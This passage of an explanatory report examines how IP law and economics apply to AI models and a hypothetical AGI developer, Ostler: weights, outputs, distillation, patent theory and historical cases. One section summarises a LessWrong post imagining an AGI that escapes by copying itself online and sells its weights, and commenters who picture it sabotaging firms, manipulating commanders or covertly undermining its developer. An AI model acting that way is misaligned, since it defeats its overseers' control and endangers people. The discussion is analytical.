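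Kluwer Copyright Blog's *Are AI models' weights protected databases?* (2024) is more open to the idea that weights have a human author. It suggests that high-level control over training might be enough, although the resulting weights are often unpredictable and hard to interpret. It treats their functional nature as a greater obstacle to copyright, because each weight is an instruction that can be written only as that number.

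A developer could also train its model to memorise text that the developer owns, then argue that anyone who copies the weights copies the text. Henderson and Lemley doubt that an AI company would argue this in court, because authors who sue AI companies over training data make much the same argument.

In March 2023, Meta asserted copyright in its Llama models by sending takedown notices to unofficial sites that hosted them. It gave up after the files had spread widely and people began to contest the notices. The episode left open whether the copyright was valid, but it suggests that even a valid copyright might offer little protection once weights are in circulation.

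If a court accepted that weights are a kind of work that copyright covers, Ostler might do slightly better in the UK, where a computer-generated work can legally have an author. The EU's database right looks less promising, because EU law defines a database as a collection of independent items that users can access individually, and a single weight is useless outside its model.

That leaves trade secret law, which Musser describes as often the only legal protection for what AI companies own. A federal statute applies alongside state law. Trade secret law protects the weights on Ostler's own servers and other material that patents and copyright may not cover, such as abstract methods and knowledge of what failed.

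The reasonable steps that the law requires of an AI company include encryption, limits on which employees can access the weights, and monitoring for attempts to extract them. The company also needs rules against employees pasting confidential material into other companies' AI tools.

A government order to publish the weights would destroy the secret, and Ostler might have a constitutional claim to compensation. After a leak, Ostler could still sue the person responsible, even if the weights had become generally known.

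### Text, pictures and inventions that a model produces

The computer scientist Stephen Thaler brought the two leading US cases on AI outputs. In *Thaler v. Perlmutter*, he sought copyright in a picture, *A Recent Entrance to Paradise*, that he said a machine had made autonomously. The federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. ruled in 2025 that copyright requires a human author. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case on 2 March 2026, as Tiwari notes in a *Berkeley Technology Law Journal* post.

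If Ostler's model writes an essay without human help, anyone in the United States may copy it. A user can own what they add by editing the model's work or by creatively selecting and arranging it. The Copyright Office does not think prompts alone make the user the owner of the output. In its example, a user asks for a poem about copyright law in Shakespeare's style, and the system decides the rhymes and the words of each line.

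Other countries give AI-generated works more copyright protection. The UK treats a person as the author of a computer-generated work. In China, the Beijing Internet Court held in 2023 that a user owned the copyright in an AI-generated picture because the user had put effort into choosing and adjusting the prompts.

Thaler also filed patent applications that named an AI system as the inventor. In Thaler v. Vidal (2022), the Federal Circuit held that an inventor must be a natural person, and the Supreme Court again declined to review the ruling. The decision did not rule out patents on inventions that people make with the help of AI. At least one person must have conceived the invention, which means forming a definite and permanent idea of it in enough detail that a skilled person could make it without extensive research.

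In November 2025, the patent office replaced its 2024 guidance on how to apply this rule. The new guidance compares AI systems to laboratory equipment and research databases. If one person worked with an AI system, the office asks only whether that person conceived the invention. If several people worked with one, the office applies the usual rules on joint inventors to the people and ignores the AI.

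A person can still get a patent when a machine did most of the work. Suppose a chemist asks Ostler's model for compounds that block a certain enzyme, and it returns fifty structures with instructions for making them. The chemist rejects forty-nine, alters part of the last one and has a laboratory make it. The chemist can then apply as the sole inventor. The patent office does not generally require applicants to disclose their use of AI, and there is no human colleague to object to being left off the application.

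The chemist would have a much weaker claim to inventorship if they had simply accepted the model's first answer and run a routine test. Chambers and Partners warns that an invention may have no valid inventor if an AI system proposes the experiments and generates the solutions on its own. Applicants must be candid with the patent office, and a court can refuse to enforce a patent if they hid that AI conceived the invention. But a challenger would usually need the chemist's prompts and logs to prove this, and would get them only in a lawsuit. Many patents on largely machine-made inventions could therefore go unchallenged unless they became valuable enough to justify a lawsuit.

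The patent would belong to the chemist or the chemist's employer, not to Ostler. Henderson and Lemley found that OpenAI and Anthropic assign to their users whatever rights they may have in outputs. Ostler would hold rights mainly in what its own staff produced with the model, which gives it a reason to use an AGI internally instead of selling access.

A strict application of the inventorship rule would leave an AGI's most independent discoveries free for anyone who learned of them to use, but Ostler might keep them secret. Law360's *The Pros And Cons Of Protecting AI As Trade Secrets* (2024) notes that companies may keep outputs secret even when they have no human author or inventor. Sprankling's *Trade Secrets in the Artificial Intelligence Era* treats it as an open question whether such information should qualify as a trade secret and who should own it. Secrecy would protect a manufacturing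 process used inside a factory, but not a product that competitors could buy and take apart.

AI could also make patents harder to get. As AI tools become standard in a field, examiners may regard the results of routine AI searches as obvious. Published AI-generated descriptions can count as earlier work against a patent application, even with no human author. A charity with a capable model could publish thousands of designs so that nobody else could patent them.

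### Distillation

Tiwari examines four kinds of law that might stop a competitor from distilling Ostler's model (training its own model on the answers Ostler's model gives) and finds a gap in each.

Copyright doesn't protect the answers, because they have no human author. The competitor's model doesn't copy Ostler's code either. *Law and Adversarial Machine Learning* (2018) argued, before large language models were in wide use, that a reconstructed model would probably not share the wording of the original's code even if it performed the same function.

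Trade secret law is harder to assess because Ostler's weights are secret, but it gives its answers to anyone who pays. The best precedent for Ostler is Compulife v. Newman, in which the defendants hired a hacker to copy 43 million insurance quotes from a public website and built a competing service. Although anyone could look up a single quote, a federal appeals court accepted in 2020 that the whole database could be a trade secret, and that it might be improper to obtain it with a bot that gathered more quotes than any person could. In 2024 the court confirmed that the defendants had acted improperly.

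Mayer Brown's *Developing an IP Strategy for Protecting AI Assets and Outputs* applies this reasoning to accounts that sent a competitor's model millions of questions and are believed to be linked to the Chinese company DeepSeek. Tiwari points out that the Compulife defendants went beyond what a public website implicitly allows, whereas a paying API customer has express permission to send large numbers of questions. Tiwari adds that the defendants needed to copy part of Compulife's copyrighted code to do the scraping, which a distiller does not need to do.

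The competitor could also argue that distillation is reverse engineering, which trade secret law permits. Henderson and Lemley consider it unclear whether training on a model's answers counts as reverse engineering. If a court accepted the argument, Ostler would have to rely on its terms of use.

Ostler could sue a customer who broke its ban on distillation, but federal copyright law may block the claim. It overrides state-law claims that are equivalent to copyright claims, and US courts disagree about when a contract claim is equivalent. In ProCD v. Zeidenberg (1996), one appeals court held that a simple two-party contract is different from copyright because it binds only those who agreed to it. Courts that follow ProCD would probably let Ostler's claim proceed.

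Other courts might not enforce such terms. The website Genius published song lyrics it did not own and sued Google for copying its transcriptions in breach of its terms. A New York-based appeals court rejected the claim in 2022 because Genius was trying to control copying, which copyright law governs. Henderson and Lemley think Ostler's position would be almost identical to Genius's. In X Corp. v. Bright Data (2024), a California judge likewise refused to let the social network X use its terms to create what amounted to a private copyright system over its users' posts.

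Antitrust law, which prohibits unfair restraints on competition, could cause further trouble. Ostler is generally free to refuse a customer, but courts are more suspicious when a company supplies only customers who promise not to compete with it.

Even an enforceable ban would not bind a competitor that bought the answers from a data broker. When Henderson and Lemley wrote in 2024, AI companies had suspended accounts for breaking their terms, but none had sought damages or a court order. They suggest one reason is that AI companies collect training data from other people's websites, and winning a case against a distiller could help the owners of those websites sue them.

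Computer-access law is also a poor fit. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main US statute against hacking, prohibits access without authorisation, but a customer with a valid account has authorisation, even if it uses the service for a forbidden purpose. Ostler would have a better argument against a banned competitor that returned under false names.

Tiwari wants Congress to prohibit large-scale extraction intended to reproduce a competitor's model, with exceptions for research, testing and work on compatibility. Pending bills deal only with foreign distillers. A general ban would give developers a right that current IP law does not, to stop competitors from training models on answers they had paid for. The lack of this right helps prevent one company from controlling AGI, because competitors can catch up without stealing anything, but it also lowers the reward for building the original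 model.

### The rights compared

Under US law, Ostler's position would be roughly as follows.

| Part | Main right | Strength | Duration | Does independent development defeat it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | Copyright | Strong against literal copying, weak against a rewritten program | 95 years from publication or 120 from creation, whichever ends first, if employees wrote it | Yes |
| Training data | Trade secret, sometimes copyright in the selection | Strong against theft, weak once public | Secret: until generally known. Copyright: as for code | Yes |
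| Patented training method | Patent | Strong if it survives a court challenge, but competitors may use another method | 20 years from filing | No |
| Secret training method | Trade secret | Strong against theft | Until generally known | Yes |
| Weights on Ostler's servers | Trade secret | Strong against theft | Until generally known | Yes |
| Published weights | Doubtful copyright, plus licence terms | Weak | Uncertain | Yes |
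| Text and pictures from the model | Copyright in human contributions only | None for purely machine-made work | As for other human works | Yes |
| Inventions made with the model | Patent if a person conceived them, otherwise secrecy | Weaker as the model does more of the work | Patent: 20 years from filing. Secret: until generally known | Patent: no. Secret: yes |
| Ban on distillation | Contract | Uncertain against customers, none against strangers | As long as the terms apply | Yes |
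| AGI as a general capability | None | None | None | Nothing to defeat |

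## Economic theory: when exclusive rights create lasting monopoly

Economists judge rights like Ostler's by comparing the inventions they bring about with the use they prevent. This comparison helps distinguish a right that temporarily rewards a developer from one that permanently keeps rivals out, but it can't settle whether anyone should control AGI.

### What exclusion costs

Economists call a formula non-rival because one person's use of it leaves no less for anyone else. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (Korinek, 2024) describes IP as a source of artificial scarcity because it lets creators charge for things that everyone could otherwise share. Model weights are non-rival, since copying them leaves the original intact, but the chips that run them are rival.

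Arrow (1962), in *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, argues that once an invention exists, society gains most if everyone can use it for no more than the cost of passing it on. At that price the inventor earns nothing, so nobody has a financial reason to pay for the research. A patent lets the inventor charge, but then some people who would have benefited go without. Secrecy has the same drawback if only the owner uses the invention. Nordhaus, in *The Optimal Life of a Patent*, also notes that information costs a lot to produce and little to reproduce. He expects that, without intervention, firms will avoid producing it, keep it to themselves or sell it in markets with too little competition.

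Suppose the demand for a year's access to a program is P = 100 − Q, where P is the price in dollars and Q is the number of buyers, and serving an extra buyer costs nothing. A monopolist's revenue is (100 − Q) × Q, which is highest when Q is 50. The monopolist therefore charges $50 and earns $2,500 a year. Most of the fifty buyers would have paid more than $50, and their gains add up to $1,250. If access were free, a hundred people would use the program and gain $5,000 between them. The monopoly destroys $1,250 of value a year, because fifty people who value the program at less than $50 go without it.

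Now suppose the program costs $20,000 to write. If anyone could copy it at once, the price would fall to zero and nobody would write it for profit, so users would lose the whole $5,000 a year. Eight years of monopoly would repay the developer, ignoring interest. Each further year would waste another $1,250 without being needed to get the program written. Arditti (1966), in *A Word on Optimal Patent Life*, therefore proposed giving each invention just enough protection to make the project worth starting.

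A patent office would struggle to set a separate term for each invention, because it would have to know each project's costs and prospects. In a 1969 book, Nordhaus instead looked for the best single term for all inventions. A longer term leads to some inventions that nobody would otherwise have made, but it also prolongs the monopoly on those that firms would have made anyway. Budish, Roin and Williams (2016) restate the model in simpler form in *Patents and Research Investments*. A firm goes ahead with a project if the chance of success times the years of monopoly times the yearly profit is at least the project's cost. The best term depends on how many more projects firms would start if it were a year longer, and they found "essentially no credible empirical evidence" on that.

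Market size also matters. If the program had twice as many buyers at every price, the developer would recover its $20,000 in four years instead of eight. *IP and Market Size* (2016) concludes that protection should shrink as markets grow. AGI would have an enormous market, which favours short protection, but it might also be enormously expensive to build.

### Temporary and lasting monopoly

A monopoly in Arrow's sense needs barriers to entry. A firm that is briefly the only supplier because it invented something, but can't keep out newcomers with inventions of their own, is closer to a competitor than to a monopolist.

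Arrow showed that a monopolist behind such barriers has less to gain from improving its product. With the same demand, suppose each unit costs $40 to supply and an invention would reduce this to $20. The monopolist's profit would rise from $900 to $1,600, so the invention is worth $700 to it. If many firms competed, they would already be selling 60 units at $40 each, and an outside inventor could charge them a royalty of $20 a unit and collect $1,200. The monopolist gains less because the new profit partly replaces profit it was already making.

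Arrow acknowledged one counterargument, that a monopolist may capture more of an invention's value than an inventor in a competitive industry could. The model also assumes that firms want profit. A company with secure control of AGI might improve it slowly if it only wanted revenue, but quickly if it wanted military or political power.

Intellectual property (IP) that only stops copying gives its holder a temporary monopoly, because rivals can build something better. The monopoly lasts if the IP also covers something rivals need to build anything better.

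### When an early right blocks later work

IPdigit's *A primer on cumulative innovations* (2014) observes that inventions in software and electronics usually build on earlier ones. Scotchmer (1991), in *Standing on the Shoulders of Giants*, argued that the first inventor should receive something for the foundation that later inventors use, but that later inventors must keep enough to make their work worthwhile. Gallini (2013) warns that stronger patents may discourage valuable follow-on inventions that might infringe the earlier patent.

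Suppose a company, Ostler, has patented a training method, and a smaller company, Tanner, has an idea for an improvement that works only with that method. The improvement would cost $80 million to develop and earn $100 million. Ostler could license its patent to Tanner for $10 million, and both would gain. Jerry Green and Suzanne Scotchmer showed in 1995 that an early patent need not block a worthwhile improvement if the two sides bargain efficiently.

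Bargaining can fail when one side knows more than the other, as it does in a 2009 model by James Bessen and Eric Maskin. Suppose Ostler can't tell whether the improvement would cost Tanner $30 million or $80 million, and thinks both equally likely. Tanner would accept a royalty of just under $20 million in either case, but would accept one of just under $70 million only if the cost were low. Ostler asks for the higher royalty because it would still bring in almost $35 million on average. Half the time, the cost is $80 million and Tanner abandons an improvement that would have earned more than it cost.

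Bargaining gets harder if Tanner needs licences from several owners. If ten owners each demanded a modest-looking 15% of Tanner's revenue, the total would exceed that revenue. Ostler might also refuse to license at any price if the improved model would replace its own. Licensing AGI could end Ostler's sole control of it, and perhaps no royalty would make up for that.

In *The Nature and Function of the Patent System*, Kitch argued that granting patents early in an invention's development can increase what society gets from its research spending. A single owner can coordinate later work so that ten laboratories don't all pursue the same improvement. This works best if the owner wants others to succeed and can judge who should try what. This argument is a poor defence of a patent on a step towards AGI if the main worry is that one company will direct everyone's research.

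Trade secrets don't block later work in this way, but they make it more expensive. Arrow noted that nobody knows at the start of a line of research which approaches will work, so it makes sense to try many and drop the weaker ones as results come in. This requires researchers to see each other's results. If five AI companies keep their results secret, each might pay for the same failed training run, and the richest could best afford the loss.

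### A hypothetical model with four months' lead

Suppose Ostler spends $1 billion on a model that earns $300 million a month after running costs, as long as no rival can match it. Once a rival does, competition removes all the profit. If rivals need four months to copy the model, Ostler earns $1.2 billion and finishes $200 million ahead. If they need two months, it earns $600 million and loses $400 million. It breaks even if copying takes three and a third months.

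Ostler needs a longer lead if its projects might fail. If one project in five produced nothing worth selling, a four-month lead would bring in only $960 million on average, less than the cost. But Ostler may keep earning profits after a rival catches up. Scherer (2014), in *First Mover Advantages and Optimal Patent Protection*, criticises the usual theory for neglecting the benefits of being first, such as a good reputation and experience in making the product. If Ostler still earned $40 million a month after rivals matched it, it would recover its $400 million loss in ten months, provided customers still wanted the model for that long.

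Now suppose a legislature abolishes IP in AI models, and this reduces the time rivals need from four months to two, perhaps because engineers who leave Ostler can take its methods with them. A rival can then enter the market sooner, but it still has to find, say, $500 million for chips and data centres before it can serve customers.

Control would spread if several companies already had the hardware and lacked only Ostler's methods. If just two companies had enough hardware, they would keep control, and anyone else with a copy of the model would have to rent their machines. Korinek lists computing power, data and specialised talent as barriers that could leave one company or a small group in charge of the AGI market.

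Control could also move to developers that don't need to profit from their models. A two-month lead is too short for a company that has to repay investors, but it would not deter a government that wanted the model for its army, or a large company that gave models away to attract customers to its other products. Repeal might drive out commercial developers and leave AGI to organisations that customers and investors have less influence over.

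The fall from four months to two is uncertain. After repeal, Ostler would not have to reveal anything, and it could tighten its security, or stop selling access and use the model only in its own business. Gallini notes that patents lead inventors to disclose inventions they would otherwise keep secret. Abolishing patents alone could therefore lengthen Ostler's lead if rivals had been learning from its patent applications.

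### Whether less investment would be a loss

If Ostler cancels the model because a two-month lead won't earn back the cost of building it, users lose a product they would have valued. Arrow expected private firms to invest too little in research even with patents, because research is risky and inventors can't collect all the benefits. Weaker IP would increase that shortfall.

Arrow's comparison left out harm to people who neither make nor buy the invention. Anyone who thinks that AGI could cause a catastrophe, or give its controller permanent power, may welcome a delay that leaves more time for alignment research and new laws. Shorter patent protection might cause such a delay. *A Minimum Optimal Patent Term* argues that, up to a certain length, longer protection makes firms innovate earlier, perhaps so much earlier that the patent also expires sooner. For example, a firm offered five years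 of protection might wait until 2040 to invent something and hold the patent until 2045. With ten years of protection, it might invent the same thing in 2033, and the patent would expire in 2043. The argument treats earlier invention as a benefit, but for AGI it could be harmful.

Weakening IP would still be a crude way to slow development. It would deter companies that need revenue, whether or not they were careful, and have little effect on a reckless government. It could also make the remaining companies hurry. If Ostler's methods leaked while it was testing a model, each week of testing would shrink its lead.

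Public money could replace some of the lost investment. Gallini and Scotchmer (2002), in *Intellectual Property*, note that IP is only one of several ways to reward inventors. Arrow concluded that governments or other bodies not guided by profit would have to fund research for society to get the right amount. Public funding would separate the reward for invention from the price users pay, though the funder might still want to control the result.

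A comment by C. J. Hitch, published with Arrow's paper, describes how public funding can reduce competition. Before the Second World War, American aircraft makers built prototypes at their own expense, and the best one won a production contract. By about 1960, a new aircraft or missile could cost between $0.5 billion and $2 billion to develop, which was too much for a company to risk. The Air Force therefore chose a winner from drawings and usually paid for only one design, which ended the competition. A government that funded AGI might likewise decide it could afford only one developer.

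### When AGI makes the inventions

The trade-off between rewarding inventors and excluding users assumes that inventing is expensive. *AI-Generated Inventions* (de Rassenfosse, Jaffe and Wasserman, 2023, *Southern California Law Review*) considers what happens to patents if a machine can invent on its own at no cost. The machine needs no reward, so the usual reason for a patent on each invention largely disappears. But someone still has to pay for the machine, and may not do so if everyone can use what it invents. De Rassenfosse and colleagues could not say whether a patent on the machine alone would be enough incentive.

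Patents on every invention an AGI makes could earn its owner far more than is needed to recover the cost of training it. If an AGI that cost $1 billion to train produced 10,000 patentable inventions, and each earned its owner $2 million, the owner would collect $20 billion, twenty times the cost. *AI-Generated Inventions* compares the machine and everything it invents to one very large invention, with a high initial cost and almost no cost for each addition. The theory of cumulative innovation fits this case badly because it usually assumes that different firms make the later inventions.

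De Rassenfosse and colleagues think the cost of bringing an invention to market is a better argument for patents. A machine might design a drug for nothing, but a company would still have to test it on people, and few companies would pay for the tests if competitors could then sell the same drug. Before 1980, the US government usually offered only non-exclusive licences to the inventions it owned. Companies licensed fewer than 5% of the government's 28,000 patents, compared with 25–30% of the federally funded patents that companies were allowed to keep. Those companies may have kept the more promising inventions, so exclusivity may not explain the whole difference.

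Patents can also help an inventor find a manufacturer. Arrow noticed that buyers can't judge information until they have seen it, and by then they no longer need to pay for it. A patent lets the inventor describe the idea without losing control of it. This benefit matters less if the owner of an AGI also owns factories, or if the AGI can plan production and marketing so cheaply that there is little investment left to protect. Drug trials would probably stay expensive for longer, because they need time and human volunteers.

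The owner of an AGI could threaten competition by collecting patents much faster than anyone else. *AI-Generated Inventions* cites a model by Choi and Gerlach in which a firm's growing stock of patents always weakens its rival's incentive to develop a new product. Many of the patents might be worthless individually and useful only for threatening competitors. They could also overlap, so that a company making one product would need permission from many owners.

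In this way a short lead in AI could become a long lead in other industries. Suppose Ostler has AGI four months before anyone else and spends those months filing patents on batteries, medicines and machine tools. A rival that later develops AGI may independently invent many of the same things, but it could not use them for up to twenty years. The US rule that a human must conceive a patented invention would limit this strategy, as long as courts could tell whether a human or the AI had conceived each invention.

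Korinek argues that AGI may justify rebalancing rewards for inventors against everyone's access to knowledge, including reassessing how long protection lasts. The present rules could give AGI's developers and owners too much economic power. But Korinek expects land, energy and raw materials to remain limited even if computers and robots become cheap. A company that could freely use Ostler's battery design would still need lithium and somewhere to build the factory.

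De Rassenfosse and colleagues also imagine a world in which everyone already knows every possible invention or can easily look it up. Nobody would need a reward for inventing, but companies might still need one for testing and manufacturing. The government could then auction the exclusive right to develop each invention, much as it auctions radio frequencies. But the owner of a profitable AGI could outbid almost everyone for these rights.

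### What the weights would be worth to a rival

In the LessWrong post *Rogue AGI Embodies Valuable Intellectual Property*, Xu and Shulman (2021) estimate how much of an AGI's commercial value lies in its weights. They use "intellectual property" to mean valuable knowledge, whether or not a court would protect it. In their example, a company called Alpha spends $1 trillion to create an AGI named Alice, which escapes by copying itself onto the internet. Alpha has between a hundred and a million times more resources than the escaped copy, but the copy has its own weights, which could account for a large part of Alpha's expected revenue.

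Xu and Shulman compare Alice to a rogue employee of a trillion-dollar hedge fund. The employee has only $100 million, or 0.01% of the fund's wealth, but knows its secret trading strategies. If competitors would pay for the strategies, the employee may in effect take closer to 10% of the fund's value. The same reasoning would apply to someone who stole the weights of an obedient AGI.

Alice could sell the model's weights to Beta, a company that wants to compete with Alpha. Xu and Shulman assume that a monopoly on the model is worth one to three times its training cost, that competition would halve the available profit, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. They conclude that the weights are worth between $50 billion and $1.5 trillion to Beta. Their assumptions give $50 billion at the lower end but $750 billion at the upper end, so the $1.5 trillion figure seems to leave out the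 halving.

Xu and Shulman expect that if investors anticipate AGI, they will spend so heavily that the market for such models becomes a moderate share of the world's wealth. The weights would then be worth a smaller but still very large share. The same investors would bid up the price of chips and researchers, making entry more expensive regardless of IP law.

Xu and Shulman list legal action against pirated IP among the things that could reduce Beta's market share. Abolishing trade secret protection could therefore raise the price of stolen weights and give thieves a stronger motive.

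Several LessWrong commenters disputed the argument. Donald Hobson objected to measuring power by resources at all, because an escaped AGI could steal, sabotage companies or manipulate military commanders without first becoming rich. Daniel Kokotajlo agreed and compared Alice to the conquistadors, who defeated far larger societies. He added that the copy of Alice still at Alpha might refuse to work for it or quietly undermine its plans. These objections suggest that the market price understates what the weights could do for someone willing to break the law.

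Ben Pace thought the price was too high because two competitors can keep undercutting each other until they reach the cost of production, so a second seller might destroy much more than half of the profit. Xu replied that in theory perfect competition should push the price down to the cost of supplying one more user, which is very low for software. Xu had looked briefly for data on what happens in practice and found none. If Pace is right, stolen weights might be worth little to a company that planned to sell access to the model, but a government that wanted to use the model against its enemies could still pay a great deal for them.

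## Historical cases in which patents were suspended, shared or opened

How much an early patent holds back later inventors depends on whether they can reach a deal with its owner, which theory alone can't predict. Governments and courts have sometimes taken patents away from their owners or made the owners share them, and economists have used these episodes to measure the effect. Most of these studies count patents or citations. Applicants have to cite the earlier patents their inventions build on, so when a patent begins to attract more citations, more inventors are probably building on it. These counts miss inventions that companies kept secret, and they don't show who ended up controlling an industry.

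### German chemical patents after the First World War

German firms dominated synthetic chemistry before the First World War, and between 1900 and 1910 they received 70% of US patents on synthetic organic compounds. In October 1917, Congress passed the Trading with the Enemy Act, which let American firms use enemy-owned patents if this helped the war effort. Congress later let the government confiscate the patents. The government took more than 4,500 chemical patents, and the Chemical Foundation offered them to American firms for less than the market price. The foundation licensed 727 of the patents to 326 firms between 1919 and 1926. The licences were non-exclusive, so several firms could use the same invention.

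These were compulsory licences, meaning the law gave permission without the owner's consent. In *Compulsory Licensing*, Moser and Voena (2012) asked whether they led Americans to invent more. The patent office sorts inventions into narrow subclasses. Moser and Voena used almost 130,000 patents from 1875 to 1939 to compare 336 subclasses in which an American firm had taken at least one licence with 6,912 others in the same branches of chemistry. After the war, American inventors obtained about 0.15 more patents a year in each licensed subclass than in the others. The average was 0.62, so this was an increase of nearly 25%, which they round down to about 20% in their conclusions.

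Tariffs and better scientific training also helped American chemists in these years, but in subclasses without licences too. The wartime absence of German competitors is harder to rule out as an explanation, because it may have mattered most in the fields that Germans had dominated. If so, French inventors, who could not use the licences, should also have patented more in those fields, but their patenting did not rise.

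The main weakness is that American firms chose which patents to license, and might have chosen fields that were about to grow anyway. They seem instead to have favoured fields where Americans had produced a smaller share of patents. Americans had produced only 50% of earlier patents in the subclasses they licensed, compared with 85% across all the subclasses where licences were on offer. Moser and Voena also looked at how many patents were available for licensing, which the firms did not choose, and found that each additional one raised American patenting by about 9%. The patent office often lists an invention under several subclasses, and when Moser and Voena counted only the main one, the increase from having any licence fell to 8% and was no longer statistically significant, although the effect of each additional licence still was.

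The benefits also arrived slowly, becoming statistically clear in 1927 and strongest after 1931. Allowing for about three years between patent application and grant, American firms needed six to nine years to make full use of most licences.

One reason was that the patents omitted details. The German company BASF had patented the Haber-Bosch process for making ammonia, describing the apparatus, temperatures and pressures in detail but avoiding details about the catalysts. The American company Du Pont found that its first batches of indigo dye came out green. The Winthrop Chemical Company had acquired the German firm Bayer's patents and production machinery, but the authorities had jailed or deported the German supervisors, and nobody left knew how to run the machines. Winthrop could not work out how to make the sixty-three drugs it was supposed to sell.

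The licences helped American industry catch up with German industry, but they did not mainly help small firms. Du Pont, already very large, took 234 of them. Its patenting increased about four times as much in subclasses where it held a licence as in subclasses where another firm did. Moser and Voena do not treat this as proof that the licences caused the difference, because Du Pont may have picked licences to suit its existing research.

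Germans kept inventing after losing their patents. They obtained 259 US patents in these fields in 1911, 32 in 1919 and 353 in 1930. Baten, Bianchi and Moser examined patents in Germany and found that the American licensing was associated with 28% more invention in Germany. New American competitors may have given German firms a reason to improve their products.

This is encouraging for anyone who wants to open existing patents, but we can't infer much from it about a permanent ban. The German firms had done their research before the war and could regard the seizure as a one-off. If a legislature permanently barred enforcement of AGI patents, investors would know before they paid for the research.

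### The Bell System

In the 1950s, the American Telephone & Telegraph Company (AT&T) provided nearly all long-distance and most local telephone service in the United States. Its subsidiary Western Electric made more than 90% of the country's telecommunications equipment, using research from Bell Laboratories. Together they formed the Bell System.

The US government sued in 1949 to separate Western Electric from AT&T and split Western Electric into three competing companies. The Department of Defense, which relied on Bell Laboratories for military research, lobbied against a break-up. In January 1956 the parties agreed to a consent decree, a settlement with the force of a court order. AT&T kept Western Electric intact but had to license all 7,820 of its existing patents without royalties and stay out of every business except telecommunications. These patents made up 1.3% of all US patents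 in force.

*How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) uses the decree to study what happens when a monopolist loses its patents but its market otherwise stays the same. In their 2017 working paper, the researchers matched 4,533 of Bell's older patents with 70,180 patents from other owners that had the same year, technology class and number of citations before the lawsuit. Both groups continued to attract similar numbers of citations until 1954. From 1955 to 1960, other companies cited the Bell patents 17% more often than expected from the comparison. The rise began before the decree because Bell had already offered to license its patents in 1954.

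Four companies, including General Electric and Westinghouse, already had access to Bell's patents under earlier agreements. These companies did not start citing the patents more often, so it is unlikely that citations rose elsewhere because Bell's fields had become more promising. Former Bell employees didn't account for the rise either, though several important researchers left around this time to join or start other companies.

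The effect was small in absolute terms, at about 0.02 extra citations per patent per year, or roughly 940 citations if it was the same for all of Bell's patents. Watzinger and colleagues estimated that the resulting inventions were worth up to $5.7 billion in today's money. The American Economic Association's *Antitrust and innovation* (2021), a summary of the published version, gives $5.8 billion. Both figures are upper limits because they assume nobody would have made any of these inventions without the decree.

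Young and small companies and individual inventors gained most. They increased their citations of Bell's patents by 32%, compared with about 6% for everyone else. Before the decree, Bell had charged royalties of 1% to 6% of sales and asked for less from companies that could offer patents in exchange, but new companies had few to offer. Gordon Moore, co-founder of the chip maker Intel, later credited the antitrust suit with allowing an independent semiconductor industry to get started in the United States.

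In telecommunications, however, Watzinger and colleagues found no increase, even though about 42% of Bell's patents were most likely to be used there and the government had brought the case to open that market. The decree let any manufacturer copy Bell's telephone, but the copies had almost no buyers because Bell's own telephone companies bought their equipment from Western Electric and refused to connect telephones that anyone else had made. Bell faced further complaints until a second lawsuit, filed in 1974, led to its break-up in the 1980s.

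The conclusion about telecommunications depends on the assumption that open patents would otherwise have helped about equally in every industry. It could be wrong if the telephone business had run short of ideas, but citations to Bell's telecommunications patents followed much the same trend as citations to its other patents. Citations are also an imprecise measure because patent examiners add some of them.

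Bell itself kept doing research. It built on its own patents slightly less than before, but the drop was smaller than the increase among other companies, and the staff of Bell Laboratories grew from 10,000 in 1955 to 12,000 in 1960. However, regulators allowed Bell a set rate of return on its investment, so losing royalties gave it little reason to cut spending. An AI developer that had to repay investors from the profits on one model might react very differently.

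Bell does, however, seem to have delayed some of its patents. The decree made patents free only if they were issued before 24 January 1956, and Bell could still charge reasonable royalties on later ones. From early 1955, the applications Bell had filed in 1953 began to become patents more slowly than those of other companies. If a law suspended AI patents issued before a certain date, a developer such as Ostler would have the same incentive to delay.

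### Which rights get in the way

American courts provide a larger set of cases, because they regularly strike down patents that should never have been granted. Galasso and Schankerman (2015), in *Patents and Cumulative Innovation*, studied patent appeals in the Federal Circuit, which assigns its judges at random. Some judges are more likely than others to invalidate a patent, so whether a patent survives depends partly on which judges happen to hear the case. Galasso and Schankerman could therefore compare invalidated patents with similar ones that survived.

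Galasso and Schankerman found that citations to a patent rose by 50% on average after an appeals court invalidated it, and that the whole effect came from small firms building on patents that large firms had held. Patents had blocked later work in computers, electronics and medical instruments, but not in drugs, chemicals or mechanical technologies. The result for computing is the most relevant to AI and fits the Bell case. The main weakness of this evidence is that patents that reach an appeals court are not typical. Watzinger and colleagues point out that each was important enough for somebody to pay to challenge it, so it may have blocked more work than an ordinary patent would.

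The lack of an effect in chemicals seems to conflict with what happened after the First World War. The difference may be that modern chemical firms can usually buy the licences they need, whereas the German firms had little reason to help American beginners. Galasso and Schankerman found that the effect depended on how easily the parties could bargain.

Research on human genes shows that the kind of IP matters too. Around 2000, the publicly funded Human Genome Project and a private company, Celera, were both sequencing human DNA. The public project released its data for anyone to use, while Celera sold access to its database under contracts that restricted what customers could do with the data. Celera could keep a gene exclusive for up to two years, until the public project sequenced the same gene.

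Williams (2013), in *Intellectual Property Rights and Innovation*, compared genes that Celera sequenced first with genes that were public from the start. Celera's restrictions reduced later research and product development by 20% to 30%, and the gap remained after the restrictions ended. The main doubt is whether the two groups were equally promising. If the public project reached the medically interesting genes first, Celera's would have attracted less research even without the restrictions. However, Williams found a reduction across a range of statistical methods.

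Sampat and Williams (2019), in *How Do Patents Affect Follow-On Innovation*, then studied patents on genes and got a quite different result. Their records of successful and failed applications showed that patented genes had looked more valuable even before they were patented, so simply comparing patented and unpatented genes would have been misleading. They instead compared genes in successful applications with genes in failed ones, and also used differences in how strict patent examiners are. Neither method showed that patents had an important effect on later research or investment. This result is an average, however, and could conceal a few genes on which a patent did a great deal of harm.

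One likely reason for the difference is that patents are published. A scientist could read a patented sequence, start work and seek a licence later, if at all, but had to accept Celera's terms before using its data.

Ostler's position is similar to Celera's, because it keeps its weights private and sells access on its own terms. The gene studies therefore suggest that its secrecy and contracts could hold back other people's work more than its patents do. Celera kept its rights, but they stopped mattering because a public project repeated the work and gave away the results. Somebody would have to pay for a second AGI to end Ostler's exclusivity in the same way.

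### Wartime secrecy orders

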